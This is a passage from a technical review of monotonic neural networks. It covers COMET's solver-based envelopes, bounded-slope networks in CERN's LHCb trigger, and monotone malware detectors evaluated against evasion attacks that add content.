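For a pocket of false negatives, the upper envelope removes the pocket and the lower envelope enlarges it. The made-up GPA classifier wrongly rejects students between 3.2 and 3.8, as well as those between 2.0 and 2.2. Its upper envelope accepts everyone from 2.2 upwards, leaving only the open error between 2.0 and 2.2. Its lower envelope gives everyone between 1.9 and 3.5 a score of 1.9, because the network's score falls to 1.9 at a GPA of 3.5. The threshold is 2.2, so the lower envelope rejects everyone below 3.8. This increases the range of false negatives from 0.8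 grade points in the original network to 1.8.

Exact monotonicity therefore guarantees that no error stays enclosed, while the choice of envelope determines whether the error shrinks or grows.

Neither envelope removes both false-positive and false-negative pockets. Suppose the planted classifier also has a mirror-image pocket of false negatives around (0.8, 0.5), so that the two pockets together cover 2.3% of the square. Either envelope removes one pocket but extends the other, which leaves an error of 4.0%.

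If the two pockets were at different values of z, a modeller could use the lower envelope for one range of z and the upper envelope for the other. The result would still be monotone in x, because monotonicity in x only restricts how the output varies among inputs with the same z. COMET instead uses one envelope for the whole model. For classifiers, Sivaraman and colleagues pick the one with higher training accuracy.

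This rule works if the training data include examples that the two envelopes classify differently. In the planted classifier, these examples come from the 4.0% of the square that the upper envelope gets wrong. If training examples are drawn uniformly at random, the chance that none falls there is about 2% with 100 examples and 44% with 20. When none does, the rule may have no basis for choosing between the envelopes. Pockets are most likely where data are sparse, so this could be a common problem.

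A modeller can also choose an envelope based on which type of error is worse. The lower envelope never raises a score, so it cannot create false positives, though it can create false negatives. If a positive prediction means approving a loan, a lender that worries most about bad loans might therefore prefer the lower envelope.

Neither envelope corrects errors enclosed only in the free features. For example, the earlier score h is already monotone, so both envelopes leave it unchanged.

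### Retraining on counterexamples

Retraining starts with an ordinary trained network. For each training example, the solver looks for the input with the highest score among those that should score no higher, and the one with the lowest score among those that should score no lower. If either violates monotonicity, COMET adds it to the training data. It repeats the search for every batch, so outdated counterexamples do not accumulate.

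The added inputs have no known label. In classification, COMET gives each one the label of the training example that led to it. In regression, it uses the average prediction for the example and its two counterexamples as the target for all three.

COMET's classification rule can give a counterexample the wrong label. In the planted classifier, for a negative example at (0.33, 0.5), the solver finds the peak of the pocket, near x = 0.2. COMET labels the peak negative, which is correct and helps remove the pocket. But a positive example at (0.60, 0.5) has a score of only 0.10, so the solver finds the same peak, and COMET labels the peak positive. Training on that label favors keeping the pocket. Along z = 0.5, negative examples with x between about 0.2 and 0.5 lead to the correct label, and positive examples with x between 0.5 and 0.8 lead to the wrong one.

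If the true classes are monotone, a lower input found from a negative example must be negative, and a higher input found from a positive example must be positive. Keeping only these counterexamples would avoid uncertain labels. Sivaraman and colleagues describe their rule as a heuristic and report that it did not reduce accuracy.

Unlike a gradient penalty, this search can start from a training example and find a pocket far below it in the monotone feature. But the search keeps the free features fixed, so the example must match the pocket in all of them, which is unlikely when there are many. The envelope does not need a matching training example, because it runs a new search from every input it receives.

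### Results on four datasets

Sivaraman and colleagues tested COMET on two regression and two classification datasets. They averaged results over three random splits, except for the Adult income data, where they used one. The networks were small, with three layers of 12 or 16 units.

| Dataset | Monotone features | Measure | Ordinary network | Envelope only | Retraining only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
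| Car fuel economy | Weight, engine size, horsepower | Mean squared error | 9.33 | 9.63 | 8.63 | 8.81 |
| Boston house prices | Number of rooms | Mean squared error | 14.37 | 14.19 | 12.24 | 11.54 |
| Boston house prices | Crime rate | Mean squared error | 14.37 | 14.02 | 11.66 | 11.07 |
| Heart disease | Blood pressure, cholesterol | Accuracy | 85% | 85% | 86% | 86% |
| Adult income | Capital gain or weekly hours | Accuracy | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |

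Retraining clearly helped on house prices. On fuel economy, the improvement was smaller than the variation between splits. On heart disease, accuracy rose by one percentage point, which is less than one patient in a test set of about 61.

On average, retraining reduced the number of test inputs with a violation by 62%. According to the preprint's appendix, the number fell from 39 to 15 cars on the fuel data and from 60 to 40 patients on the heart data. For one of the two Adult features, it fell from 84 people to none. But more retraining was not always better. When the researchers selected the version of each regression network with the fewest violations, its envelope had a higher error than the original network's.

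The "envelope only" results come closest to a before-and-after test of exact monotonicity, because they compare the same network with and without the correction. On the heart data, the network violated monotonicity for 99% of test patients, but average accuracy stayed at 85% with the envelope. The correction may have moved few scores across the threshold, or it may have fixed some errors and created others. Sivaraman and colleagues do not report which predictions changed, so the results do not show whether the network had any misclassified pockets. Anyone repeating the experiment could list the test inputs where the network and its envelope disagree and check which is right.

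They also ran a test that comes close to creating misclassified pockets on purpose. They copied 1% of the data and changed the monotone feature and label of each copy to contradict the expected trend. On the heart data with both features monotone, COMET was then 81% accurate, compared with 77% for the ordinary network. With one monotone feature, the difference was at most one percentage point, and on the Adult data there was no difference. They measured overall accuracy but did not examine the areas around the altered points.

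In the published reviews of *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, one reviewer argued that a single outlier could spread through the envelope. For example, if one person with no income had a high credit rating, everyone might get one. The reviewer later accepted the researchers' reply. The paper points out that COMET builds the envelope from the trained network, so an outlier matters only if the network has learned it. If it has, the upper envelope spreads the error to every input that is at least as high in the monotone features and identical in the free ones. With no free features, a false positive at the lowest possible input would make every prediction positive.

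### Time per prediction

The main practical drawback is that every prediction needs a solver. Sivaraman and colleagues found that solver-based predictions took a similar time to ordinary ones for small networks, but the time grew quickly with network size and much less with the number of monotone features. The largest network they timed had three layers of 128 units. One of the paper's reviewers noted that the solver is not guaranteed to return an answer within a reasonable time, and another thought the method most useful for offline work, where delays do not matter.

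The later study *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (2021) gives a rough idea of the delay. Its algorithm finds explanations, which are minimal sets of features that are enough to fix or change a prediction. If a fully monotone classifier predicts the same class at the lowest and highest corners of a box, it predicts that class everywhere in the box, so the algorithm only has to check those two corners. Finding one explanation therefore takes up to two predictions for each of the seven features in the fuel data. On COMET's envelope for that data, the algorithm took an average of 105.92 seconds per car, of which the classifier took 105.90. Each car had 2.35 explanations on average, which suggests about three seconds per prediction.

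With only one monotone feature, a modeller can avoid the solver. They choose 100 values of the feature and round each input down to the nearest one. They then run the network at that value and every lower one, and return the highest score. Rounding never reverses the order of two inputs, so the result is exactly monotone. This takes at most 100 ordinary predictions, though inputs that round to the same value get the same score. For a lower envelope, the modeller takes the minimum over that value and every higher one. With three monotone features, the same approach could take a million predictions.

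### Later use

The 2021 study is the clearest case of other researchers running COMET. Later papers mostly use COMET as a point of comparison. Nolte and colleagues copied its 2020 results and reported better ones for their own network, with 89.6% accuracy compared with 86% on heart disease and an error of 7.58 compared with 8.81 on fuel economy. Sartor and colleagues also included COMET in their 2025 comparison. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) still lists the same two COMET figures, while the best methods in its tables reach 91.3% and 6.2. The test sets are small and the experiments used different splits, so these gaps are uncertain. Even so, accuracy no longer justifies running a solver at every prediction. COMET is still useful for correcting an existing ReLU network without retraining it.

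Researchers have continued to train on counterexamples. Wurm considers both this approach and monotone architectures reasonable. *SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) moved the guarantee from prediction to training. It puts a large network between two much simpler ones, which set lower and upper limits on the large network's internal values. The solver leaves out the large network and searches for violations that the limits would allow. Training then adjusts the weights, and if the solver finds no more violations, the model is proved monotone and can make predictions without a solver.

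Francobaldi and colleagues acknowledge that this can enforce more than the property requires. For exact monotonicity, the excess could be large. The solver treats any value within the limits as possible, so even two almost identical inputs must have their scores in the right order for every such value. Taken literally, this means the lower and upper limits must nearly coincide wherever they affect the score, which leaves the large network little influence on it. Francobaldi and colleagues tested monotonicity only on synthetic data.

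## Monotonic networks with a bounded slope

COMET must search for violations at every prediction because nothing limits how steeply an ordinary network's score can fall as an input increases. Nolte and colleagues set that limit during training and add a term that rises at least as steeply, so the total never falls. The limit also controls how close a misclassified input can be to one that is classified correctly with confidence.

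### A rise that outweighs every fall

Let g be a network whose score changes by at most λ when any one feature changes by 1. More precisely, for any two inputs x and x′,

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ λ · Σᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|.

With S as the set of monotone features, the final score is

f(x) = g(x) + λ · Σ_{i in S} xᵢ.

The slope of g in each feature lies between −λ and λ. Adding λxᵢ for each monotone feature therefore gives f a slope between 0 and 2λ in that feature, while its slope in each free feature stays between −λ and λ. For a feature that should lower the score, the modeller subtracts λxᵢ instead.

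The made-up GPA classifier has slopes of 1, −1 and 1, so it can serve as g with λ = 1. Adding the GPA to its output gives slopes of 2, 0 and 2, which turns the dip between 2.7 and 3.5 into a flat stretch. The total reaches 4.0 at a GPA of 2.0 and never drops below that at higher GPAs, so a threshold of 4.0 classifies every student correctly. In practice, training fits the whole sum to the data, so g adapts to the added term.

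The limit has to apply to each feature separately. Many other designs instead limit the length of the gradient, which is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes. For f to be flat in two monotone features at once, g must fall at rate λ in both, so its gradient has length λ√2. A limit of λ on the length would therefore prevent f from being flat in both features at the same input.

### Normalized weights and sorted units

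*Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, as the 2021 paper that introduced the method is called, enforces the limit by normalizing the weights during training. One version, for which a proof of flexibility exists, works as follows:

```
for each batch:
    limit every first-layer weight to the range from −λ to λ
    for each unit in each later layer:
        s ← sum of the absolute weights entering the unit
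        divide those weights by max(1, s)
    f ← g(x) + λ · (sum of the monotone features)
    update the weights using the loss on f
```

When a feature changes by 1, each first-layer unit changes by at most λ. The algorithm scales the weights entering each later unit so that their absolute values add up to at most 1. For example, the absolute values of 0.9, −0.6 and 0.5 add up to 2, so the algorithm halves all three weights. Each later unit therefore cannot change by more than the largest change in the layer before it. The same normalization has to apply after the last update, when the network makes predictions.

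The activation must not increase slopes, but it shouldn't reduce them either, as ReLU does. To compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a network needs two output weights of 1, whose sum exceeds the limit of 1. Nolte and colleagues cite a proof that ReLU networks normalized with λ = 1 cannot compute |x| at all. This matters for monotone networks because f is flat only where g falls at exactly the maximum rate.

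They therefore use GroupSort, an activation that divides a layer's units into groups and sorts the values in each. If a group contains x and −x, sorting gives −|x| and |x|, so a single output weight of 1 on the larger value produces |x|. Anil, Lucas and Grosse proved in 2019 that GroupSort networks with this normalization can approximate any function that respects the slope limit. A modeller can therefore approximate any partially monotone function with bounded slopes by choosing a large enough λ.

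Nolte and colleagues also describe a version that normalizes each column of every weight matrix separately. It trained better in their tests, but they had no proof that it is equally flexible.

Their PyTorch package is called `monotonicnetworks` (until July 2023, `monotonenorm`). Adapted to a single score, the example in PyPI's *Lipschitz Monotonic Networks* looks like this:

```
from torch import nn
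import monotonicnetworks as lmn

g = nn.Sequential(
    lmn.LipschitzLinear(2, 32, kind="one-inf"),
    lmn.GroupSort(2),
    lmn.LipschitzLinear(32, 1, kind="inf"),
)
f = lmn.MonotonicWrapper(g, monotonic_constraints=[1, 0])
```

The list `[1, 0]` makes the score increasing in the first feature and places no monotonicity constraint on the second. The list is worth setting explicitly because the package makes every output increasing in every feature by default. The original example has two outputs, so its predictions need not be monotone.

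### Accuracy with very small networks

Nolte and colleagues compared their networks with the certified networks of Liu and colleagues. The table gives the number of trained parameters in brackets. For the X-rays, that number excludes the large image-processing network, which both methods trained together with the rest.

| Dataset | Measure | Certified network | Bounded-slope network |
|---|---|---|---|
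| COMPAS | Accuracy | 68.8% (23,112) | 69.3% (37) |
| Loan default | Accuracy | 65.2% (8,502) | 65.4% (753) |
| Chest X-rays | Accuracy | 66.3% (12,792) | 70.0% (1,043) |
| Blog comments | Root mean squared error | 0.158 (8,492) | 0.160 (2,225) |

The difference in size is more striking than the difference in accuracy. A network with 13 inputs and two hidden layers of two units has 37 parameters, so the COMPAS network needed only a few hidden units. On the blog data, a network with 177 parameters that used only selected features reduced the error to 0.155.

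Krasnov and colleagues still counted the method among the strongest monotone designs in their 2026 comparison, where the best results were 69.6% on COMPAS and 70.1% on the X-rays. But Nolte and colleagues' table has no unconstrained network, so it doesn't show how monotonicity affected performance.

### Selecting particle collisions at CERN

Nolte and colleagues developed the method for LHCb, an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Protons collide there far too often for the experiment to record every collision, so software called a trigger selects in real time which collisions to keep and permanently discards the rest.

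The topological trigger looks for particles that contain a beauty quark. These typically fly about a centimetre before they decay, and their decay products have high momentum at right angles to the beam. Candidates that are farther from the collision point or have higher momentum should therefore score higher. Physicists also want to keep extreme candidates because these candidates might come from undiscovered particles, which the training data cannot contain.

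In a version with two features, an ordinary network rejected candidates with low momentum and very large displacement. Some background events also have very large displacements, so a network can learn to reject the whole region. The real decays rejected there are false negatives. The region reaches the edge of the feature range, so it is an open error region, not a pocket. Monotonicity can remove this kind of error too, because once the classifier accepts a candidate, increasing its displacement cannot lead to a rejection.

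The monotone network kept a nearly constant share of real decays at lifetimes above a few picoseconds, but it kept a few percent fewer overall. A monotone model built from decision trees also fixed the problem, but its jagged decision boundary could complicate later analysis.

*Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system* (Delaney, Schulte and colleagues, 2023) describes the full trigger. One network scores pairs of particles and is monotone in 4 of its 9 features, and the other scores groups of three and is monotone in 7 of 17. Before scoring, the software clips each feature to within five standard deviations of its mean, which preserves monotonicity.

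Delaney and colleagues tested the two-particle network on simulated decays of a type left out of training. It kept more of the highly displaced candidates than an unconstrained network of the same size, and about as many of the rest. The share of candidates it kept still dropped at the largest displacements. They attribute this to the free features, which can look more like background there.

Schulte, Delaney and colleagues chose λ to balance sensitivity to real decays against sensitivity to measurement error. After scanning different values, they used 1.75 for the two-particle network and 2.0 for the three-particle one (*Development of the Topological Trigger for LHCb Run 3*, 2023). These values were small enough that changes within the detector's resolution could not alter the score significantly.

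The trigger still uses these networks, as Albrecht, Bertolin and colleagues (2026) report in *Decorrelation of neural networks from particle lifetimes*. The average number of visible collisions at each crossing of the proton beams has risen from 1.1 to 5.3, so the software more often combines tracks from different collisions into a false candidate with a long apparent lifetime. The paper finds that the networks therefore learn to penalize long lifetimes despite the constraint.

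In one type of simulated decay, the share of candidates that the two-particle network kept fell by about 2.5 percentage points per picosecond at lifetimes above 4 picoseconds. An additional training penalty reduced the decline to 1.1 points per picosecond. The networks are exactly monotone in the chosen features, but lifetime is not one of their inputs, and the unconstrained features vary with it. Albrecht and colleagues note that some of the momentum constraints applied only from 2022 to 2024.

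### How near an error can come

Suppose the score changes by at most L per unit of distance, where distance is the sum of the absolute changes in all features. Suppose also that a correctly classified input has a score at least m from the threshold. A misclassified input of the same true class has a score on the other side of the threshold, so the two scores differ by at least m and the inputs are at least m/L apart.

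*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) states this rule for L = 1 and a threshold of 0, where the safe distance equals the absolute value of the score. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) shows that, for classifiers with one output per class, the slope limit alone cannot guarantee a larger safe distance.

For a bounded-slope monotone network, L is 2λ if any feature may change. Suppose λ = 1 and the threshold is 0. Suppose also that the test result is monotone and runs from 0 to 1, while age is free and rescaled so that 0 to 1 covers 50 years. If the network correctly rejects an applicant with a score of −0.2, no false positive lies within 0.2/2 = 0.1 of that applicant.

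If only age differs, L is λ, so the minimum distance doubles to 0.2, or 10 years. A false positive with the same test result must therefore be at least 10 years older or younger. If only the test result falls, the score cannot rise, so there can be no false positive at any distance.

The slope limit also gives confident errors a minimum size. If the network wrongly accepts someone with a score of 0.1, it must also accept everyone with the same test result who is less than five years older or younger. This makes the error easier to find when age is the only free feature. But with ten free features, the region where acceptance is guaranteed covers only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ of their combined range.

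All these distances depend on the units of the features. LHCb rescales its features to similar ranges, and a modeller can make the score less sensitive to an unreliable feature by scaling that feature to a smaller range.

### Why neither property implies the other

A slope limit does not rule out pockets. The planted two-feature classifier has slopes up to about 8.3. Dividing its score by 10 brings every slope below 1 but changes no predictions, because the threshold is 0. The pocket remains, but its peak score falls from 0.30 to 0.03. The margins shrink by the same factor as the slopes, so the ratio m/L stays the same.

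Monotonicity does not keep errors away from confident correct predictions. The earlier score h is monotone in the test result x but has a band of false positives between two ages. Replacing 0.005 with 0.00005 in its formula makes the band ten times narrower, and h stays monotone. At x = 0.3, the modified h wrongly accepts an applicant with a score of 0.1 and correctly rejects one who is a year older with a score of about −0.2. A network with λ = 1 could not produce this pair of scores, because its score can change by 0.3 only over an age difference of at least 15 years.

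Together, the two constraints ensure that every error region is open and that errors in the free features are separated from confident correct predictions by a minimum distance. The second guarantee is useful only if the network's margins are large compared with L. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) warns that when a network is trained without regard to margins, the guarantee can be valid but cover only distances close to zero.

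### The cost of a small slope limit

A small L can make a sharp true boundary hard to learn. If applicants with a test result of 0.50 pass and those with 0.49 fail, then with L = 2 their scores can differ by at most 0.02, so at best one is 0.01 above the threshold and the other 0.01 below. The usual training loss converts a score s into a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which is 50.25% for a score of 0.01. Classifying these applicants correctly therefore barely lowers the loss, and training may misclassify them to improve the scores of others.

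Béthune and colleagues stress that the limit restricts the slope of the score but not the shape of the boundary. They trained a network with L = 1 to fit a snowflake-shaped boundary that was almost fractal. Another reached 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, so a slope limit alone does not stop a network from memorizing noise.

They attribute much of the difficulty to the loss. Multiplying the score by a constant τ before computing the loss has the same effect as raising L. In one example, each class consisted of a large group with 90% of the data and a small one with 10%. With a low τ, the network treated the small groups as noise, and with a high τ it fitted them. A low τ might therefore prevent a pocket caused by a few wrong labels, but it could also make the network ignore a genuine small group.

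In *Real-time lepton identification at LHCb in Run 3 using Lipschitz neural networks*, Casais Vidal, Richardson and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off directly in LHCb's newer networks for identifying muons and electrons. These networks use the slope limit and GroupSort, but the paper describes no monotone term. The researchers chose the smallest limit that did not reduce performance on validation data, and compared each network with an otherwise identical one whose limit was too large to affect it.

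On ordinary simulated data, the two versions performed identically. When the researchers shifted two muon detector stations by 20 mm in opposite directions, the limited network identified 83% of muons, compared with 75% for the other. When they made the electrons' energy deposits 30% wider, the figures were 81% and 76%. A tighter limit would have helped more under such large distortions, but the researchers did not use one because it would have made the networks less accurate under normal conditions.

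## Monotone malware detectors under attack

A slope limit protects a classifier against small changes in its input, but malware authors can make large ones. They can add as much harmless content as they like to a malicious program, because the program only has to keep working. Removing content is harder, since the malicious behaviour may depend on it.

Monotonicity suits this imbalance. If malware is the positive class and every feature records something that a program contains or does, adding content never lowers a feature value, so it cannot lower a monotone detector's score. A detector that catches a malicious program therefore also catches every version of it with harmless additions, however large.

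The motives are one-sided too, since malware authors want their programs to pass as benign and hardly anyone gains from making a benign program look malicious. Researchers can also attack the same detector with and without the constraint, a comparison missing from most of the experiments described so far.

### Features that attackers can only raise

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, built a monotone detector from XGBoost decision trees rather than a neural network. Their data covered 1.1 million programs that the scanning service VirusTotal examined between 2011 and 2014. They labelled a program malicious if at least four antivirus products flagged it.

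They started with about 200,000 yes-or-no features and asked which ones an attacker could easily switch on or off. They dropped features that were easy to change in both directions, such as the network addresses a program contacts. This left about 100,000 features, some of which they had to redefine:

- A program can load the same library in two ways, and swapping one for the other is easy. They merged the two into a single feature.
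- Attackers often use a packer, a tool that hides a program's contents. Changing packers would switch one feature off and another on, so a single feature now records whether the program uses any packer.
- Removing a trusted company's digital signature is easy, but obtaining one is hard. The feature is therefore 1 when the signature is missing.

The guarantee depends on these judgements. Microsoft describes malware authors who obtained trusted certificates by impersonating real businesses, so a signature is not always hard to get. Incer and colleagues reduced this risk by trusting only well-known signers with at least 100 benign programs and no malicious ones in the training data.

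### The loss in detection

To imitate real use, Incer and colleagues trained each detector on 500,000 scans from before a chosen date and tested it on the next 40,000. Over five dates, the monotone detector caught an average of 61.9% of malware with a false-positive rate of 1.0%, while an ordinary detector caught 74.6% with a false-positive rate of 0.9%.

They call this difference of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. But the ordinary detector used all the features, so the difference combines the effect of monotonicity with the effect of dropping half the features. They do not report results for an ordinary detector trained on the reduced features, which would have separated the two effects.

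Combining the two detectors, so that a program was flagged if either one flagged it, recovered most of the loss. With stricter thresholds for both, the combination caught about 73% of malware with a false-positive rate of about 1%. The monotone detector alone caught 56%, and an attacker cannot hide any of those programs by adding content. An attacker could still hide the 17% that only the other detector caught.

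The combined detector is not monotone, so it can have misclassified pockets. If only the ordinary detector flags a benign program, adding content may remove the flag, and the false positive could be surrounded by correctly classified programs.

In late 2018, Microsoft took a similar approach by adding monotone logistic regression models to its Defender antivirus. These models compute a weighted sum of features and convert it into a probability. They ran alongside ordinary models and caught less malware overall, but they detected some that the others missed because of its harmless-looking features. Microsoft reported, apparently in 2019, that one monotone model was the only model to block malware on an average of 200,000 devices a month. It gave no false-positive rate, so this benefit is hard to weigh against the false alarms.

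### Neural detectors with non-negative weights

In *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, Kouzemtchenko (2018) trained Keras networks on 129,013 Android apps, 5,560 of them malicious. The networks had two hidden layers and used 545,333 yes-or-no features. The attack could only switch on features from an app's manifest, the file that declares its components and permissions.

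The attack got 96.7% of malicious apps past the ordinary network but none past the network with non-negative weights. Without an attack, both networks missed 6.29% of malware, but the false-positive rate was 0.75% for the non-negative network, up from 0.21% for the ordinary one. Among 1,000 apps with the dataset's proportion of malware, the non-negative network would raise about seven false alarms instead of two, and both networks would catch about 40 of the 43 malicious apps. The non-negative network also trained for three times as long, so the constraint may not account for all of the differences.

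Kouzemtchenko then tried to recover accuracy by penalizing negative weights instead of forbidding them. The best penalized network had a higher evasion rate than the strictly constrained one, and more false positives and false negatives. One possible reason is that a small negative weight adds little to the penalty but can still have a large negative effect if a later layer multiplies it by a large positive weight.

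He also tested distillation, a defence that trains a network on another network's softened predictions. The attack rarely succeeded when it used the distilled network's own gradients. But 95.3% of the altered apps he had made for the ordinary network also fooled a distilled one. Distillation had made the errors harder for the attack to find but had not removed them. A low evasion rate may therefore mean only that the attack was weak, whereas the guarantee for additions does not depend on the attack used.

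In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Fleshman, Raff and colleagues applied the same Keras constraint to MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. They also constrained three logistic regression models: one that looks for particular six-byte sequences in programs, and two spam filters that look for particular words. They attacked all four by adding content, using full knowledge of each model.

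| Classifier | Evasion, ordinary | Evasion, non-negative | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 95.4% | 0.6% | 94.1% | 89.4% |
| Byte sequences | 100% | 0% | 95.5% | 91.1% |
| Spam, 2006 data | 100% | 0% | 96.5% | 82.6% |
| Spam, 2007 data | 100% | 0% | 99.7% | 93.6% |

The accuracy figures are for unaltered programs and messages. MalConv lost accuracy mainly because it missed more malware. The share it caught fell from 97.2% to 88.8%, while about 91% of its alarms were still correct. A constrained model cannot use signs that a program is harmless, so it raises an alarm only when there are enough signs of malice. Fleshman and colleagues consider this acceptable because antivirus companies generally prefer missed malware to false alarms.

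These models each produced a single score. Fleshman and colleagues cite a proof that a non-negative network ending in a softmax is equivalent to some unconstrained network, so non-negative weights alone do not protect such a network.

### When an addition lowers a feature

The 0.6% of files that still evaded MalConv show that a guarantee about features may not hold for changes to the file itself. MalConv pads each file to a fixed length with a special value. Malicious files in the training data tended to be shorter, so the network learned to treat padding as a slight sign of malice. Adding content, even random bytes, replaced some of the padding and removed that sign.

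*Mal2GCN* (Kargarnovin, Sadeghzadeh and Jalili, 2021) traces the problem to MalConv's first step, which looks up eight numbers for each byte. Replacing one byte with another can lower some of those numbers, so non-negative weights do not make the network monotone in the file's contents. The paper also reports that later studies evaded the constrained MalConv by adding content. The 0.6% result therefore applies only to the attack that was tested.

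Their own detector counts the library calls and text strings in each of a program's functions, then passes these counts through a network that follows the calls between functions. On 58,157 files, non-negative weights reduced its accuracy from 97.4% to 96.4%, and MalConv's from 95.0% to 90.5%. The choice of features can therefore greatly reduce the accuracy lost to monotonicity.

But the proof treats the structure of the program as fixed. It covers code added inside existing functions, which can only raise the counts. The network also averages over functions, so adding a new function can lower an average. In general, an add-only guarantee can safely use counts as features, but not averages or proportions.

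### The cost on identical features

In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) compared several monotone models on the same features. They used data on Twitter spam and websites that secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency, so the results may not carry over to malware files.

They chose some directions by what a change would cost an attacker. In 6,125 posts offering Twitter accounts for sale, accounts with more followers cost more, so they required that the spam score never rise with the number of followers. An attacker could then use follower count to lower the score only by paying for more followers.

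On the spam accounts, an ordinary neural network caught 86.4% of spammers and one with non-negative weights caught 78.3%, both with a false-positive rate of 2.5%. Making decision trees monotone lowered detection only from 87.0% to 86.7%, while false positives rose from 2.3% to 2.7%. Much of the neural network's drop in detection therefore seems to come from the method used to enforce monotonicity. The network used ReLU units, and non-negative weights limit such a network to convex scores, which may explain part of the drop.

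### Substitutions and removals

An attacker who rewrites a program can remove or replace features, which a guarantee about added features does not cover. Chen and colleagues therefore add other requirements to monotonicity. One is that when the model is at least 98% confident that an account is a spammer, changing any single feature from a list of features that are easy to change must not make the model classify the account as legitimate.

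To enforce the requirements, an integer programming solver similar to the one Liu and colleagues used for certified networks checks the model's rules. If the solver finds a violation, training adjusts the rules and the solver checks again. A model that met five requirements, including monotonicity, caught 81.6% of spam accounts with a false-positive rate of 2.4%, while ordinary trees caught 87.0% with a false-positive rate of 2.3%. Training the verified models for this dataset took a median of 29 hours, compared with about a minute for the ordinary trees.

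Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, instead transform the features so that known substitutions cannot lower them. Suppose a program calls two equivalent functions a and b times. Replacing one call to the first function with a call to the second changes (a, b) by (−1, +1). The score of a detector that is monotone in a and b can drop because a falls. A monotone function of the sum a + b is unaffected because the sum stays the same. Incer and colleagues made this kind of correction by hand when they merged the two ways of loading a library.

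ERDALT, the method that Gimenez and colleagues propose, learns such combinations from examples of attacks. A linear layer L transforms the features, and a monotone network computes the score from the result. If an attack changes the features by δ, then

L(x + δ) = L(x) + L(δ).

If no entry of L(δ) is negative, no transformed feature falls, so the score cannot fall. The same holds for any sequence of attacks that each meet this condition. Training uses a penalty to push the entries of L(δ) above zero for the known attacks. An attacker may know a change that was missing from the training examples, so Gimenez and colleagues call the trained detector empirically robust, not certified.

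They tested four versions on EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features. Robustness is the share of 200 detected malicious programs on which all eight automated attacks failed. The detection measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random malicious program scores higher than a random benign one.

| Linear layer | Monotone network | Detection (AUC) | Robustness |
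|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| No | Yes | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Yes | No | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| Yes | Yes (ERDALT) | 93.0% | 96.0% |

Monotonicity without the linear layer made the detector easier to evade. EMBER's features include proportions, such as how often each byte occurs, and adding other bytes lowers these proportions. Because the score was forced to rise with these features, attackers could reliably lower it by adding bytes. With the linear layer, monotonicity raised robustness from 91% to 96%, or from 182 programs to 192.

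Choosing features may matter more than constraining the network. When Gimenez and colleagues dropped every feature that any of the example attacks had lowered, no attack succeeded against ordinary boosted trees, which reached an AUC of 93.8%. Monotone trees on the same features also resisted every attack, but their AUC was only 86.7%. The constraint brought no measurable gain in robustness in this test, though only the monotone trees are proven to resist all changes that lower none of the remaining features. The ordinary trees were tested on 200 programs, and finding no evasions among them is still compatible with a true evasion rate of about 1.5%.

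*More Is Never Less* (2026) applies monotonicity to models that treat an input as a collection of parts, again to resist additions. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) instead adds random noise to the features and certifies each prediction against changes up to a certain size. The certificate can cover small removals, but an attacker can exceed the limit by adding enough content.

### Evasion rates are not counts of pockets

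An attack that adds content starts with a malicious program that the detector catches, then increases the program's feature values until the detector misses it. This shows that false negatives exist in one direction from a correct prediction. They form a pocket only if the detector also correctly predicts malware on every other side, and none of these studies checked for that.

The spam filters show how different the two measures are. Adding four well-chosen words was enough to get every spam message in the 2007 data past the ordinary filter. But that filter computes a weighted sum, like the digit classifiers without a hidden layer that Szegedy and colleagues tested, so it cannot contain a pocket. Non-negative weights reduced evasion from 100% to zero, and all the errors they removed were open.

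MalConv is not linear, so its errors could include pockets. However, the evasion rate stopped changing once the added content exceeded a quarter of the file's size, so larger additions did not restore detection. This result would be expected if the error regions were open, but Fleshman and colleagues optimized new content for each size and did not follow one program along a single path.

The monotone detectors also show that many errors can remain without pockets. The one that Incer and colleagues built missed 38% of malware, and by the exclusion proof, all of these errors are open.

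The closest evidence about enclosed errors comes from *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2018), a workshop paper that tested no attacks and was written mostly by researchers at the antivirus company Kaspersky. It classifies programs by their execution logs, which list what a program does as it runs. Each new line can only raise the features of the monotone networks, so once they label a program malicious, the label stays. The ordinary network could switch between "malicious" and "benign" several times within one log.

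Suppose the detector flags a benign program after 200 lines and clears it after 300. The false alarm lies between two correct predictions, so it looks like a pocket along this path, but it could still connect to the true boundary through other combinations of behaviour.

Chistyakov and colleagues trained the networks on 2.9 million logs and measured how well each one ranked malicious logs above benign ones. On complete logs, the ordinary network had an AUC of 0.999998, and the monotone networks scored between 0.987 and 0.994. The best monotone network therefore misranked about 3,000 times as many pairs as the ordinary network. Part of this loss may have occurred because the monotone networks could no longer use averages or minimums to extract features.

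The order reversed when Chistyakov and colleagues judged each log by its highest score at any moment, as a detector that can stop a running program must do. On a random sample of 1,000 logs, the ordinary network's AUC fell to 0.511, barely better than chance, while the monotone results stayed the same. This comparison puts the ordinary network at a disadvantage because it was trained only on complete logs. Chistyakov and colleagues point out that the correct label for the start of a malicious log is unclear, since the harmful part may come later. But the start of a benign log is benign, so training on those partial logs might have prevented many of the false alarms. A monotone network doesn't need this extra training for any benign program whose complete log scores below the threshold, because every earlier part of that log must score at least as low.

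## Monotone layers in a language model

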